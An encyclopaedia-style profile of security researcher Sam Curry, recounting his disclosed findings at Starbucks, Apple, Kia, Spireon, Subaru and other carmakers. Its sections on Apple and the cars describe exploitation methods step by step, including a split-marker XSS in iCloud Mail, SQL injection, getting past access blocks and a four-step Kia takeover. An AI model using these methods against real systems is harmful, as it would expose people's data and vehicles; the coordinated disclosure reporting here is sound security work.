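# Sam Curry (samwcyo): from bug bounties to flaws in cars and an AI hiring chatbot

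## How did Sam Curry become a professional finder of website flaws?

Sam Curry, known online as samwcyo, is an American security researcher who finds flaws in websites and the services behind them, reports them to the owners, and then publishes how they worked. He is best known for showing that flaws in carmakers' websites let outsiders control cars, and for finding in 2025, with his colleague Ian Carroll, that McHire, the chatbot site many McDonald's restaurants use to take job applications, exposed applicants' personal data.

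Sam Curry shares his name with an older security executive who often comments on AI in the press. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Sam Curry*, a short profile of the executive, traces his career from McAfee and RSA through Arbor Networks and Cybereason to Zscaler, where he is chief information security officer. The National Security Institute, where he is a visiting fellow, lists a June 2026 podcast in which he discusses AI and the future of work. The conference database InfoconDB seems to list talks by both men under one speaker, but Black Hat's *Sam Curry*, a speaker page from the security conference, plainly describes the Cybereason executive, with more than 20 years in the industry.

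### Bug bounties and the flaws they pay for

The younger Curry's trade grew out of bug bounty programmes, which are organisations' standing offers to pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately under set rules. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd connect companies with researchers. The programmes pay only for findings, so a researcher can search for a month and earn nothing.

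Suppose a dental practice lets its patients book online. A patient logs in with her password, and the server checks who she is, which is called authentication. Her browser then asks the server for appointment 5012 through an API, an interface that apps and web pages use to request data or actions. The server should check that the appointment is hers before answering. Checking what an identified user may see or do is called authorisation, and the practice's programmers forgot to include it. She changes 5012 to 5013 and gets back a stranger's name, phone number and treatment. Researchers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. If she tells the practice first and publishes only after it has fixed the flaw, she has followed coordinated disclosure.

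She used only a browser and didn't crack any passwords. Curry explains in Drake's *The World of the White Hat Hacker*, an article for Wharton's youth programme, that bounty hunters mostly look for flaws of this sort, trying to "exploit the logic of the web application" until it reveals or does something it shouldn't.

### From game gold to paid reports

The first flaw Curry came across was a rounding error on a video game's website. In HackerOne's *Hacker Spotlight*, an interview under his older alias "zlz", he recalls that a member of a forum for game cheats had noticed it. Players could send each other tiny fractions of the game's currency, and the service rounded each fraction up. If a player sent a thousandth of a coin and his friend received a hundredth, the pair had more money than before, and they could send it back and forth as often as they liked. Curry and his friends did this until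 they had a large amount of gold. He then began to study web application security.

Curry soon moved into paid work. He told Bugcrowd that someone showed him a bounty platform and dared him to be the first to find a flaw in a particular programme. By the summer of 2018, when he was 18, he had attracted some news coverage. *Teen makes six figures hacking Google, Facebook legally*, from FOX Business, reported that he had started hacking at 12 or 13, had quit his high-school job once he saw that he could earn money by finding flaws, and had submitted reports to Yahoo, Google and Facebook. Ranking well on HackerOne's leaderboard led him to found a business, 17security.

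Accounts of how much he had earned by then differ by a factor of five. FOX Business reported more than $100,000, citing MarketWatch, which had profiled him the same month. *Sam Curry*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives "over US$500,000" by the age of 18 and cites FOX Business, but that article doesn't contain the figure. It probably comes from a later profile, *Hacker Cashes In On Apple's Security Bounty Program* (Braue, 2021), which reported that Curry and four teammates had together earned over $500,000, when Curry was no longer a teenager.

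Curry's own statements fit the lower figure, except that $100,000 was roughly a year's income, not his total earnings. He told Drake that he had earned about that much in the previous 12 months, working 20 hours a week, and about $70,000 a year while still at school. His total by 18 was therefore presumably well above $100,000. But reaching $500,000 would have taken nearly six more years at $70,000 a year, and he only discovered HackerOne in high school.

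Curry's income from bounties varied widely from month to month. Side Hustle School's *Vigil Anti-Hacker Logs $110,000 Profit* (2019) put his bounties for 2018 at $110,000, with a largest single payment of $17,000. Some months brought in $20,000 and others nothing, and he had got into trouble by counting on a good month to be followed by another. He had also burned out from overwork, and found he earned more after cutting back from every day to a few days a week.

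In May 2020, Curry drew on this experience in *Don't Force Yourself to Become a Bug Bounty Hunter*, which is aimed at beginners who plan out goals, habits and study hours. He writes that he had worked closely with dozens of capable people who did this, and almost none of them finished what they had planned. Nearly all the successful hunters he had met simply loved the work. He includes himself among them, and says he has no routine to recommend because he never needed one. He advises anyone who has to force themselves to step back, or at least to find a way of working that they enjoy. The advice is sensible and comes from watching many people try, but the evidence for it is weak. People who are good at something and get paid for it tend to enjoy it, so the enjoyment he saw in successful hunters may partly be a result of their success.

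### The record on samcurry.net

Researchers who report a flaw are usually paid, and their reports stay private. When HackerOne asked Curry what he would change about its platform, he said he would make all reports public. He publishes some of his own findings on his site, samcurry.net. Its feed of 27 February 2026 lists 24 posts by him, dated from May 2017 to October 2025.

Five of the six posts from 2017 concern Yahoo or companies it had bought. One describes a basic flaw in Yahoo's platform for small businesses, which kept customers' details in folders that anyone with the right web address could open. An attacker who knew a customer's email address could guess the rest of the folder's address and read payment information. Titles from 2018 and 2019 often include the bounty ($12,000, $17,000, $10,000 from Tesla, $40,000). Curry posted less often after 2020, with no posts in 2021 and seven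 since, and his targets became larger: carmakers, the company behind many airline and hotel reward schemes, and millions of home modems. The latest post describes a flaw that he and Shubham Shah, a frequent collaborator, found in the back office of the poker site ClubWPT Gold.

The site is an incomplete record of his work. For example, its feed does not include the McHire findings of July 2025 or the flaw in an American airport security system that he and Carroll disclosed in August 2024.

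### The Starbucks flaw

Curry's June 2020 article *Hacking Starbucks and Accessing Nearly 100 Million Customer Records* is the best example of how he works, partly because it includes his failed attempts.

After a day on Verizon Media's bounty programme without finding anything, Curry gave up and went to buy a friend a Starbucks gift card. Some of the data that reached his browser seemed to come from a different server than the one it had contacted. In this design, which web developers call "backend for frontend", a public server forwards the browser's requests to an internal server that outsiders cannot reach directly. Starbucks had a bounty programme, so he was free to look further.

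He wanted to know whether he could change the address that the public server passed on. The first function he tried took no user input, so he had nothing to alter, and every attempt returned the site's ordinary "page not found" notice. He then found a function that took an item's identifier as input, and he replaced the identifier with an instruction to move up one folder. He got another error, but this one was in the internal system's format, so he concluded that his text had become part of an address on the internal server. This type of flaw is called path traversal, or directory traversal, because the user supplies directions to a folder where the programmer expected a name.

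A web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests, stopped Curry from moving further up the folders, but he got past it by varying the form of the request. He kept going up until the error changed again, which marked the top folder of the internal system. By then he had brought in another researcher, Justin Gardner, who tested likely folder names below it. The folders included a search service with a branch called "accounts". Curry messaged Gardner that it would be hilarious if this searched every real Starbucks account, and it did.

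The service's own count showed 99,356,059 records. The accounts and a neighbouring branch for addresses held names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. Curry and Gardner confirmed that they could search for one person by looking up Gardner. The count may not match the number of people, because the first record was a dummy with a placeholder name and a registration date in 1900, and Curry did not establish how many others were like it. He also saw folders for gift cards, rewards and billing addresses. He thought an attacker could probably have changed those too, but he and Gardner did not test it.

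The Starbucks flaw, like the one at the dental practice, was a missing authorisation check. The patient changed which record she requested, while Curry changed which service received his request. The public server forwarded text that it had not properly checked, and the internal server answered whatever the public server sent because it treated all requests from inside the company as legitimate. Neither server checked whether Curry was allowed to search all the other customers' accounts.

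Curry reported the flaw on 16 May, and Starbucks fixed it the next day. It paid him $4,000 on 19 May, and he disclosed the flaw publicly a month later. The Daily Swig article *Directory traversal vulnerability exposed 100 million customer records* reported that Starbucks fixed the flaw before anyone could exploit it, but the company had not answered a request for comment, so the basis for that claim is unclear. The payment was a tenth of the $40,000 that Curry had received for a different flaw the year before, so bounties are evidently not proportional to the number of people exposed. He described the process to Braue as a kind of selling, in which the researcher pitches a finding and the company pays based on the pitch.

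Luck played some part in the gift card, but he had been looking for this kind of flaw for a while. He had already reported a similar one to Bugcrowd, in an application that called an underlying API and let him reach other users' profiles. In September 2019 he published an analysis of a path traversal in Jira Service Desk, a help-desk product, that led from the customers' portal into the administrators' portal. Seven weeks before the Starbucks report, he gave a talk on this class of flaw at Kernelcon, a security conference. In *Attacking Secondary Contexts in Web Applications*, Curry (2020) uses "secondary context" for the internal server that receives a user's data from a web application. He describes ways to reach that server and the odd results when servers in the chain treat the same request differently. He told The Daily Swig that the class was "well known but under researched". A researcher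 who looks for the same kind of flaw at many companies can find in an evening what each company's own staff have missed, since they see only their own system.

### Palisade and Yuga Labs

Curry consulted as 17security before he used the name Palisade Security, which was either a later company or a later name for the same one. FOX Business called the firm 17security in 2018, and the biography for his Kernelcon talk still used "17security, LLC" in March 2020, after he had published his findings on Tesla and on Atlassian's Jira. Kris Yotam's wiki says he founded Palisade in 2018 and reported flaws through it to Apple, Starbucks, Tesla and Atlassian, but that date is too early. Palisade Security is not the same organisation as Palisade Research, which works on AI safety.

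According to one online biography, Palisade was bought in 2021 by Yuga Labs, the company behind the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of NFTs (digital collectibles whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain). The biography cites no announcement by either company, and the entry on Kris Yotam's wiki doesn't mention the purchase, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. Curry's job at Yuga Labs is better documented. Texas Public Radio (2022) carried a story that September about $249,999.99 that Google had sent him by mistake, and identified him as a staff security engineer at Yuga Labs who still occasionally hunted bounties.

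His job in 2026 is less clear. Some biographical notes still list him at Yuga Labs, but Coinlive, relaying a report by the news site Cointelegraph, calls him a former researcher there. It seems more likely that he has left, because a journalist would have had to learn of his departure, while biographies can stay out of date for years.

### The airport detention of 2023

Federal agents stopped Curry at Washington Dulles airport on 15 September 2023, as he returned from Japan. *Yuga Labs security engineer briefly detained at a US airport*, from crypto.news, reports that the agents were from the Department of Homeland Security and the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigation unit, and that they questioned him about a "high-profile phishing campaign". He thought the stop was a random check and handed over his phone unlocked. The agents then served him with a grand jury subpoena, an order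 to testify, in a New York investigation into wire fraud and money laundering.

Curry knew about the campaign because he had tried to help stop it. A phishing website had stolen cryptocurrency he estimated was worth millions of dollars, and he noticed that the thief had left a private key, the secret that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, in the site's code. By then, the thief had moved the money. Coinlive reports that the theft took place in December 2022 and involved 14 Bored Apes worth about $86,000 each. It traces the mistake about Curry to logs from OpenSea, an NFT marketplace. The mistake probably happened because anyone who opens a wallet with its private key looks like its owner in a marketplace's logs.

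The authorities withdrew the subpoena once they realised that Curry was not involved. He objected to their method more than to the error. He wrote that the leak of the key was widely known and his profession was easy to check, yet the agents had resorted to "using immigrations and a grand jury to intimidate me". This account is Curry's own, from a thread on X that he later deleted, and the agencies' reasons are not public.

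Curry ran a different legal risk here than he did at Starbucks. A bounty programme gives researchers permission in advance, within set limits, and he had told HackerOne that he loved how the platforms let him do this work safely. He had no such permission to test a thief's website, and it had no owner who could vouch for him afterwards. He had previously broken into a phishing operation that targeted players on the games platform Steam, which he described in a 2018 post, and nothing on his site suggests that it got him into trouble. In 2023, however, he came close to testifying before a grand jury, even though he was a publicly known researcher who worked for the company whose collectibles the thief had taken. Coinlive credits ZachXBT, an independent investigator of cryptocurrency thefts, with later tracing the wallet behind the scam to an X account that no longer exists.

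## What did he and four colleagues find at Apple in 2020?

From 6 July to 6 October 2020, Curry and four other bounty hunters (Brett Buerhaus, Ben Sadeghipour, Samuel Erb and Tanner Barnes) searched Apple's websites and internal web applications and found 55 flaws. In *We Hacked Apple for 3 Months*, Curry (2020) explains how the more interesting ones worked.

Around July, Curry was surprised to read that Apple had paid the researcher Bhavuk Jain $100,000 for a flaw that gave access to any Apple customer's account. He had thought Apple paid only for flaws in its physical products. The company had opened its bounty programme to the public the previous December, as Threatpost notes, and it offered money for any flaw "with significant impact to users", even in systems it had not listed. The payment to Jain prompted Curry to message hackers he had worked with before, and they all agreed to join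 with no guarantee of being paid. They meant it as an occasional side project, but the pandemic gave them free time, and each ended up spending a few hundred hours on it.

### Choosing targets among 25,000 web servers

Sadeghipour and Barnes, whom Curry calls the experts at this stage, began by working out what Apple had on the internet. Apple owns every internet address whose first number is 17, nearly 17 million addresses. The team counted 25,000 web servers, 10,000 of them under apple.com, and another 7,000 domains. They saved the response from each server they could reach, along with a screenshot, in a shared dashboard. They then ran a program that tried likely folder names on the more promising servers.

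The scans found some flaws directly. Twenty-two of the servers that gave remote access to Apple's network had a publicly known Cisco flaw, and an error message on a broken page contained an access token for Spotify. But the scans were mainly useful for showing how Apple's logins worked and which applications its staff and customers used. The team then picked servers that felt "instinctively more likely to be vulnerable".

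Most of the work from then on was manual. Curry told Shread (2020), in *Apple White Hat Hack Shows Value of Pen Testers*, that if automated tools could find everything ethical hackers find, there wouldn't be any ethical hackers. That was a fair assessment of scanners in 2020, which were good at detecting known flaws but not odd behaviour in a login page.

The team rated 11 of the 55 flaws as critical, 29 as high, 13 as medium and 2 as low. It based its ratings on a standard severity score and its own view of the harm to Apple's business. Apple typically fixed flaws within one or two business days, and fixed some within four to six hours.

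### Two logins that should not have worked

One of the first targets was the forum for Apple Distinguished Educators, whose members must be approved by Apple and log in with their Apple accounts. The forum ran on Jive, a commercial product that normally uses its own usernames and passwords, so Apple had built a page to connect the two login systems. The application form on that page had a hidden password field, which the page filled with the same value for every applicant.

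The team could use the password because Jive's original login still worked for anyone who knew its address, and they found the address with a few web searches. Their own accounts were still awaiting approval, so they needed the username of an approved member. They had a program try the shared password with every username of one to three characters, and it logged in within about two minutes.

They then found the administrators in the forum's user list and logged in to their accounts, which also had the same password. The forum's internal administration panel at first sent them back to the login page, but this block depended on the exact spelling of the panel's address, and they got past it with a small variation. After trying a few administrators' accounts, they reached the main one, which could install add-ons and therefore run commands on the server. From there, Curry writes, an attacker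 could have reached most of Apple's internal network.

The second login was in DELMIA Apriso, a manufacturing and warehouse system that Apple had bought from another company. Visitors could only log in or reset a password. The software opened each page, even the password-reset page, only for users with permission to see it. Someone who has forgotten their password can't log in, so the software logged every visitor to the reset page into a stand-in account called "Apple No Password User".

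The stand-in account was meant only for resetting passwords, but the team found that the account could also get a token for the system's API. The API returned a list of nearly 5,000 operations, including ones for changing shipments, inventory and employees' paydays, and for checking staff badges. Curry spent nearly six hours working out how to phrase a request. He emailed the software's maker, which didn't reply because he wasn't a subscriber. About two hours later, the team used the operation for adding an employee to create an account in Curry's name with full administrator rights.

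The forum's flaw was in authentication, because a password that everyone shares can't be used to identify the person logging in. The warehouse system had an authorisation flaw. Its software limited which pages the stand-in account could open but not what the account could do through the API.

### An email that could spread itself

The most alarming finding was a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw in iCloud Mail, Apple's email service. In XSS, a website displays one person's text in a way that makes another person's browser run it as code. The browser treats the code as part of the site, so the code can do whatever the logged-in reader can do.

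Emails can contain formatting instructions as well as words. On iCloud's web page, a filter running in the reader's browser removed dangerous instructions before the message appeared. Curry experimented with style sections, which control formatting such as fonts and colours and aren't run as code. He noticed that when an email had two style sections, the page joined their contents into one. So he split the marker that ends a style section between the two. The filter let both halves through because neither was a marker by itself. When the page joined them, they formed a complete end marker, and the browser ran the text after it as code without the reader doing anything more than opening the email.

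Mail shared a web address with the rest of iCloud, so the code could also request the reader's photos, documents and contacts. A browser restriction stopped the page from sending data to most outside sites, but the page was an email program, so the code could email the data to the attacker. The team recorded a video of the attack stealing a victim's photos.

An attacker could also have made the code forward the same email to all the victim's contacts, making it a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Curry describes this as a possibility, and the demonstration in his article covers only the theft. The worm presumably wouldn't have spread through contacts who read their mail elsewhere, since the flaw was in iCloud's own web page. But iCloud is a very large service, and people tend to open emails from friends. Curry later found a second flaw in how the same page turned web addresses into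 links. It let an attacker's code run when the reader moved the mouse over the message.

The team also used a slower form of the technique, called blind cross-site scripting because the attacker can't see where the text will end up. They entered code in ordinary fields, such as an address, a book title and their own names, and waited for Apple employees to open those records. The code ran in employees' browsers and sent back screenshots of at least three internal tools that outsiders couldn't access, used for map addresses, book publishers and customer support.

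### Records by number and requests by proxy

Some of the flaws took much less ingenuity to exploit. Companies that make electronic accessories for the iPhone apply to Apple through a portal. When the team submitted an application, their browser requested it from the server by number. They lowered the number by one and received another company's application, with names, email and postal addresses, and invitation keys that would let a stranger join that company's account. They estimated from the gap between the lowest number and their own that they could have retrieved about 50,000 applications. This was an IDOR like the one in the dental practice's booking system, and Curry found a similar flaw in McHire five years later.

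Apple had several other flaws of this kind. One, in the service for sharing locations with family, let an attacker look up any Apple customer's email address from an account number, with hundreds of numbers per request. Another revealed details of customers' support cases, including the serial numbers of their devices.

A more difficult finding was a flaw that, like the one at Starbucks, let the team send requests inside the company through a public server. iCloud could open an email attachment in Pages, Apple's word processor. The browser sent the server the attachment's address, and the server was meant to accept only addresses on Apple's mail system. The team found a way to write an address that passed this check but led somewhere else, and the server returned the contents as a document. They had already found nearly a dozen flaws that made Apple's servers send such requests, but almost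 none let them read the replies.

They used the flaw to show they could reach a store of Apple's source code, then stopped and reported it. PortSwigger's *Bug bounty hunters receive impressive security reward payout from tech giant* says they could steal source code, but Curry writes that they did not access any. He adds, presumably on Apple's word, that nobody else ever exploited the flaw. Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, told Threatpost there was no guarantee that sophisticated attackers had not already used the flaws the group found against prominent people.

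All these flaws were in Apple's web services. Schneier (2020) noted in *Hacking Apple for Profit* that the team hacked the company's networks, not its products. They watched some of the traffic from apps on an iPhone, but many of Apple's apps refused connections that the team could read. None of the five had a strong enough background in mobile security, or enough time, to examine the device itself in depth. The project therefore doesn't show how secure an iPhone was in 2020.

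### What Apple paid

By 4 October, Apple had made four payments totalling $51,500, which MacRumors itemised. The largest was $34,000 for memory leaks that contained customer data. The others were $6,500 for access to internal corporate systems, $6,000 for IDORs and $5,000 for a flaw that revealed iCloud users' full names.

Right after Curry published his article, Apple paid for 28 more flaws, according to an update quoted by Tsai (2020) in *We Hacked Apple for 3 Months*. By 8 October the team had received 32 payments totalling $288,500. The publicity may have led Apple to pay sooner, though Curry also noted that the company seemed to pay in batches.

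The last firm figure for Apple's payments is $288,500, but the final total is uncertain. Shread reported that it could exceed $500,000. Braue gave a similar figure in February 2021, but it covered bounty programmes in general, and the only Apple payment he mentioned was for $50,000.

Each person spent a "few hundred hours" on the work. If that means 300 hours each, the five worked 1,500 hours in total and earned about $192 an hour. The rate would be $289 at 200 hours each and $144 at 400. Counting only the first four payments, it would be $34 an hour at 300 hours each.

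### Whether it was enough

Much of the early criticism was based on the $51,500. One of Tsai's readers wrote that Apple looked cheap for paying researchers ten or even a hundred times less than it would pay its own employees for the same work. The comparison doesn't hold for the later total, which came to $192 an hour, because an employee paid ten times that would earn nearly $4 million a year. Another reader replied that bounties at every technology company pay less than salaries, and thought $500,000 would be much more reasonable.

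The criticism is stronger if one compares the payments with the harm the flaws could have done. When Apple opened its programme to the public, it offered up to $100,000 for a flaw that gave access to iCloud account data on its servers, according to SecurityWeek. By 8 October, the team had earned less than $300,000 for the whole project, which included two ways to take over iCloud accounts by email and nine other critical flaws. A commenter on Schneier's site called the sum "paltry" and suggested that the team should have held back a 56th flaw and asked Apple to name a price, which another commenter said reminded him of ransomware.

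Katie Moussouris, who helped set up Microsoft's first bounty programme, has made the best case against very large bounties. She told Harding (2019), in *Apple Has a Million Dollar Bug Problem*, that companies which pay outsiders too much undercut their own hiring, because people who could earn a year's salary from one flaw have little reason to take a job preventing them. She also described an Apple employee who found four flaws that would each have earned an outsider $200,000. He asked for a bonus and was told that his salary was for finding such flaws. Her argument applies best to six-figure prizes. Apple paid Curry's team an average of about $9,000 per payment, and could have raised that substantially without tempting many of its engineers to quit.

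Curry told PortSwigger that the disclosure process was "fantastic" and that he expected the final total to reflect the flaws' impact fairly. Apple had asked the team only to wait for each fix before publishing. It offered to review the article but didn't insist, and its security team gave permission to publish. Some of Apple's engineers also met the team on a video call, and Curry told Braue that they were excited about the findings. He was still waiting for money from Apple when he spoke to PortSwigger, so his praise deserves slightly less weight, but the quick fixes and the permission to publish so much detail support it.

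Other researchers were less happy with Apple's payouts. Marketplace's *Looking for worms in Apple leaves a bad taste* (2021) reports that Cedric Owens expected about $100,000 for a flaw that let malicious software past a Mac's protections, but received $5,000. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, replied that the company led the industry in average payouts and was working to improve the programme. Apple (2025) said it had paid more than $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020. That is about $44,000 each over five years, compared with an average of $57,700 each for Curry's team in three months.

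In the same announcement, Apple offered $1 million for "broad unauthorized iCloud access" and said nobody had demonstrated it yet. Apple evidently didn't count the self-spreading email as such access, perhaps because each victim had to open it.

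## How did flaws in websites give control over cars?

The first article about a car on Curry's site, *Cracking my windshield and earning $10,000 on the Tesla Bug Bounty Program*, dates from July 2019 and describes a flaw he found through his car's name. Curry had bought a Tesla Model 3, which let him name the car. He noticed that the name could be very long, so in April he entered code as the name, using the blind cross-site scripting that he later tried on Apple. Nothing happened that evening, and he forgot about it.

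Two months later a rock cracked his windshield on a road trip, and he used Tesla's app to request an appointment. When a support agent opened the car's record, the code ran in the agent's browser and sent Curry a screenshot. The agent's dashboard showed the car's current speed (81 mph), battery charge and temperature, and whether it was locked.

The dashboard's web address contained a sequential vehicle number. Curry thought an attacker could probably change the number to see other cars, and perhaps alter their settings, since support agents can send updates to cars. He didn't test either idea. The dashboard didn't load when he tried to open it, presumably because it could only be reached from Tesla's internal network. An attacker would therefore have had to work through the agents' browsers, one support request at a time. Curry wrote that Tesla released a fix within 12 hours, but the times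 he lists indicate 14.

### How a command reaches a car

Many new cars have a mobile connection through which they report their position and take remote commands. Engineers call the connection and the servers behind it telematics. When an owner presses "unlock" in the phone app, the app sends the manufacturer's server a request with an identifier for the car and proof that the owner has logged in. The server should check that this user may control this car before it sends the unlock command over the mobile network. The car doesn't check who pressed the button, so its security depends on the server's check.

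The identifier is usually the vehicle identification number (VIN), a 17-character serial number. Anyone can read it through the windshield or use an online service to look it up from the licence plate. The server uses the VIN to find which car to unlock, just as the dental practice's server used the number 5012 to find which appointment to show. If the server also accepts the VIN as proof of ownership, someone could walk through a car park, copy the VINs and use them to unlock the cars.

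### Hyundai and SiriusXM, November 2022

Curry returned to cars in the autumn of 2022. On a road trip to a conference, he and some friends stopped at the University of Maryland and experimented with the app for the campus's electric scooters. They set off every scooter's horn and headlights, which stayed on for 15 minutes. Curry recalls in *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* that they then realised nearly every car built in the previous five years could take similar commands. He told The Daily Swig in *Grand hack auto* that they wanted to see how many "horns we could honk", but soon moved on to the systems behind the horns.

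They published their first results in Twitter threads on 29 and 30 November. The first thread covered Hyundai and its luxury brand Genesis, whose apps identified owners by email address. The group bypassed the check that a user owned the address, so they could log in as any owner whose email address they knew. They could then control the locks, engine, horn, headlights and trunk of cars made after 2012. Neiko Rivera, one of Curry's main collaborators on cars, played the thief in the demonstration.

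Hyundai replied, in The Record's *Researchers find bugs allowing access, remote control of cars*, that its investigation had found no access to customers' cars or accounts other than the researchers' own. It added that an attacker would have needed the owner's email address and the researchers' script. This is a weak defence, because people often give out their email addresses and another attacker could have worked out the requests that the script automated.

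The second thread concerned SiriusXM, a satellite radio company that also runs telematics for carmakers. The group had repeatedly seen its name in the code of carmakers' apps. Stumpf (2022) reports in *Hackers Could Remotely Unlock and Start Connected Cars Through SiriusXM Vulnerability* that the service used the VIN to authorise commands. Curry recorded the requests that a carmaker's app sent and found that he could send commands to another car by substituting its VIN. He also used the VIN to get the owner's name, phone number, and email and home addresses. He confirmed the flaw for Honda, Acura, Nissan and Infiniti. SiriusXM told The Record that it had fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the report, and that nobody had used it to compromise data or change an account without permission.

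Rivera published another flaw on 30 November, which gave remote control of every internet-connected Nissan and Infiniti. He credited Curry and six others.

News reports often merged these findings. Motor1's *SiriusXM Software Flaw Let Researchers Unlock And Start Cars Remotely*, for example, begins with a Hyundai Sonata that researchers controlled through its VIN and traces the problem to SiriusXM, although exploiting the Hyundai flaw required an email address and the flaw was in Hyundai's own system. It is less clear whether the group controlled Toyota and Lexus cars. The abstract of Kernelcon's *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* (2023), a conference talk on the project, says it did. This is plausible, since SiriusXM lists both brands as customers, but Curry's written survey reports only a leak of Toyota customers' data.

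None of these flaws let an attacker drive a car. Honda said that, depending on the model, an outsider could only start the engine and work the door locks, and could not control a car in use. It also denied that the issue had anything to do with Honda. Motor1 agrees that attackers could not control the steering, throttle or brakes, and Stumpf thought it very unlikely that a thief could drive off without a key. The flaws could still have done serious harm, because a stalker could have copied a VIN in a car park, learned where the owner lived, tracked the car and unlocked it.

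In response to Honda, Curry said that companies could patch each flaw, but someone who found a similar one would regain the same access. He told The Record that the industry had paid a lot of attention to hardware and encryption and should worry about its websites and APIs too.

### The survey of January 2023

On 3 January 2023, Curry published the rest of the findings, which he had held back because the companies had not yet fixed the flaws. Besides Rivera, he credits Brett Buerhaus, who had been on the Apple team, Maik Robert, Ian Carroll, Justin Rhinehart and Shubham Shah. The survey's opening summary repeats the November findings, which is one reason people confuse the two. The table leaves out the November findings.

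| Company | Control of cars | Staff systems | Customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kia | Locks, engine, horn, location and some live camera images, using the VIN | None reported | Names and contact details |
| Porsche | Location and commands | None reported | Yes |
| Ford | Tracking and commands, through leaked access tokens | Internal telematics credentials | Yes |
| Spireon (vehicle trackers) | Commands to trackers, including disabling the starter on some vehicles | Full administrator access | 1.2 million user accounts |
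| Reviver (digital licence plates) | Location and the plate's display only | Administrator role | Yes |
| Ferrari | None shown | Back-office accounts | All customer records |
| BMW, Rolls-Royce | None shown | Any employee's account, dealer portal | Sales documents |
| Mercedes-Benz | None shown | Hundreds of internal applications | Some, through memory leaks |
| Toyota | None reported | None reported | Contact details and loan status of finance customers |
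| Jaguar, Land Rover | None reported | None reported | Contact details, scrambled passwords and vehicle information |
| SiriusXM | See November 2022 | Company file storage | Apparent user databases |

The group often got in through systems built for employees and business partners. Mercedes-Benz had a website where independent repair shops could register to request tools. The group correctly guessed that it saved new accounts in the same directory as employees' accounts, so an account they made there also worked on the company's internal source-code site and its staff chat. BMW had an API that returned the one-time code needed to reset an employee's password to anyone who requested it. The group used it to take over a demonstration account and open the dealer portal.

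The Record's *Ferrari, BMW, Rolls Royce, Porsche and more fix vulnerabilities* quotes Mercedes-Benz as saying that the flaw "did not affect the security of our vehicles". Curry doesn't report sending a command to a Mercedes, but he lists systems that Mercedes-Benz uses to communicate with customers' cars among those the group could reach. The company's statement may be true only because the group went no further. Mercedes-Benz had at first misunderstood the flaw and asked for a further demonstration of its impact.

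Spireon was the most dangerous case. It makes trackers for lenders, businesses and public services, and its old staff login page built a database query from whatever a visitor typed. This flaw, called SQL injection, let the group enter a username that removed the password check from the query and logged them in as an administrator. The main administration panel was blocked only under one exact spelling of its web address, a flaw like the one on Apple's forum, so the group got in by changing the spelling. They then used the panel to invite themselves to a random customer's fleet, which belonged to an American police department.

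On some vehicles, the Spireon administrator could disable the starter. An attacker could get someone killed by stopping an ambulance from starting, even without being able to steer it. Curry also describes how an attacker could have installed altered software on the trackers, though he doesn't report doing so.

Reviver's digital license plates had a simpler weakness. The server let customers change their own account type. The group tried different values until they found the one for administrators, then invited a new user, who received administrator powers. They could then track any customer's car and mark its plate as stolen, which also notified the authorities.

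Curry told The Record that all the companies had fixed their flaws within a week and were very responsive. Only Porsche, Mercedes-Benz and Spireon answered its questions. Spireon said it had immediately taken remedial measures "to the extent required", and Porsche said it permanently monitored its systems. In the replies quoted there, no company said whether anyone had abused the flaws. Jason Kent of Cequence Security, which sells API security, said carmakers should regularly test their APIs from the outside, as an attacker would.

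Paul Roberts, founder of the news site The Security Ledger, later testified about the findings at a US congressional hearing. In *Hacking Kia*, Curry (2024) mentions the hearing and says the flaws at more than a dozen companies exposed an estimated 15.5 million vehicles. In the survey, however, 15.5 million is the number of Spireon's devices alone, most of them in vehicles. The total for all the carmakers must have been higher, but Curry doesn't estimate it.

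### Kia: from a licence plate to the car

In 2024, Curry, Rivera, Rhinehart, Carroll and Kenneth Lugo checked some of the larger carmakers again for new flaws. They started with Kia. They already knew its website and app for owners well, so they looked at how a dealer connects a new car to its buyer's account.

They learned that the buyer receives an email with a registration link, and they persuaded some recent buyers to forward theirs. The link led to a dealers' website they had never seen. The link also contained a token, a temporary pass that let the buyer register that one car. The site's code referred to functions that seemed to be for dealers only, such as looking up a vehicle or removing its owner. They tried the lookup with the buyer's token, but the server rejected the request.

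The dealers' website sent its requests in the same format as the owners' website. So the group copied the request that creates an ordinary owner's account and sent it to the dealers' site, which created an account. They logged in and tried the lookup again, and it worked. Kia's server checked that they were logged in to the dealers' site, but not that they were dealers.

Taking over a car then took four steps:

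1. Log in to the new dealer account and receive a token.
2. Enter the car's VIN and get the owner's name, phone number and email address.
3. Use the email address to demote the owner to an ordinary user of the car.
4. Add the attacker's own account as the main owner.

The attacker could then send commands as if the car were theirs, and the real owner received no notification. The group built a tool that first used an outside service to turn a licence plate into a VIN, then carried out the attack. Going from the plate to control of the car took about 30 seconds. The group filmed the tool working on a locked rental Kia but never released the tool.

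The attack worked on any car with the necessary hardware, whether or not the owner paid for Kia Connect, the company's subscription for remote features. On nearly all models from 2022 onwards, an attacker could locate the car, lock or unlock it, start or stop the engine, and use the horn and lights. Some also gave access to a camera. On most petrol models from 2014 to 2018, an attacker could get only the car's location, or nothing at all.

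The group reported the flaw on 11 June 2024, the day they found it, and sent four reminders. Kia replied on 14 August that it had fixed the flaw and was testing the fix. Curry checked the fix and published the details in September, writing that Kia had confirmed nobody exploited the flaw maliciously. Kia was in a good position to check, since an attacker would have needed a fake dealer account, but the article doesn't explain how Kia checked.

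The Kia case supports Curry's answer to Honda. Kia had fixed the flaws found in the first project, and less than two years later the same people gained the same control through a different website.

### Subaru: one employee's account

Curry had bought his mother a 2023 Subaru Impreza on the condition that he could borrow it to try to hack it, which he did when he visited for Thanksgiving in 2024. In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry (2025) writes that he started with the owners' app but made no progress because its authorisation checks worked well. He knew from other carmakers that employee websites often had wider powers, so he asked Shah to help him look for one. They found the login page of the administration panel for STARLINK, Subaru's connected-car service, which is unrelated to the satellite internet company.

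They had no password, but the site's code included a function for resetting one. It took an email address and a new password, and didn't require a code or link sent to the employee. To find an employee's address, the pair looked up the names of Subaru engineers on LinkedIn and worked out the company's email format from a web search. They tested their guesses on another function, which returned a security question whenever an address was valid. The fourth guess was right, so they reset that employee's password and logged in.

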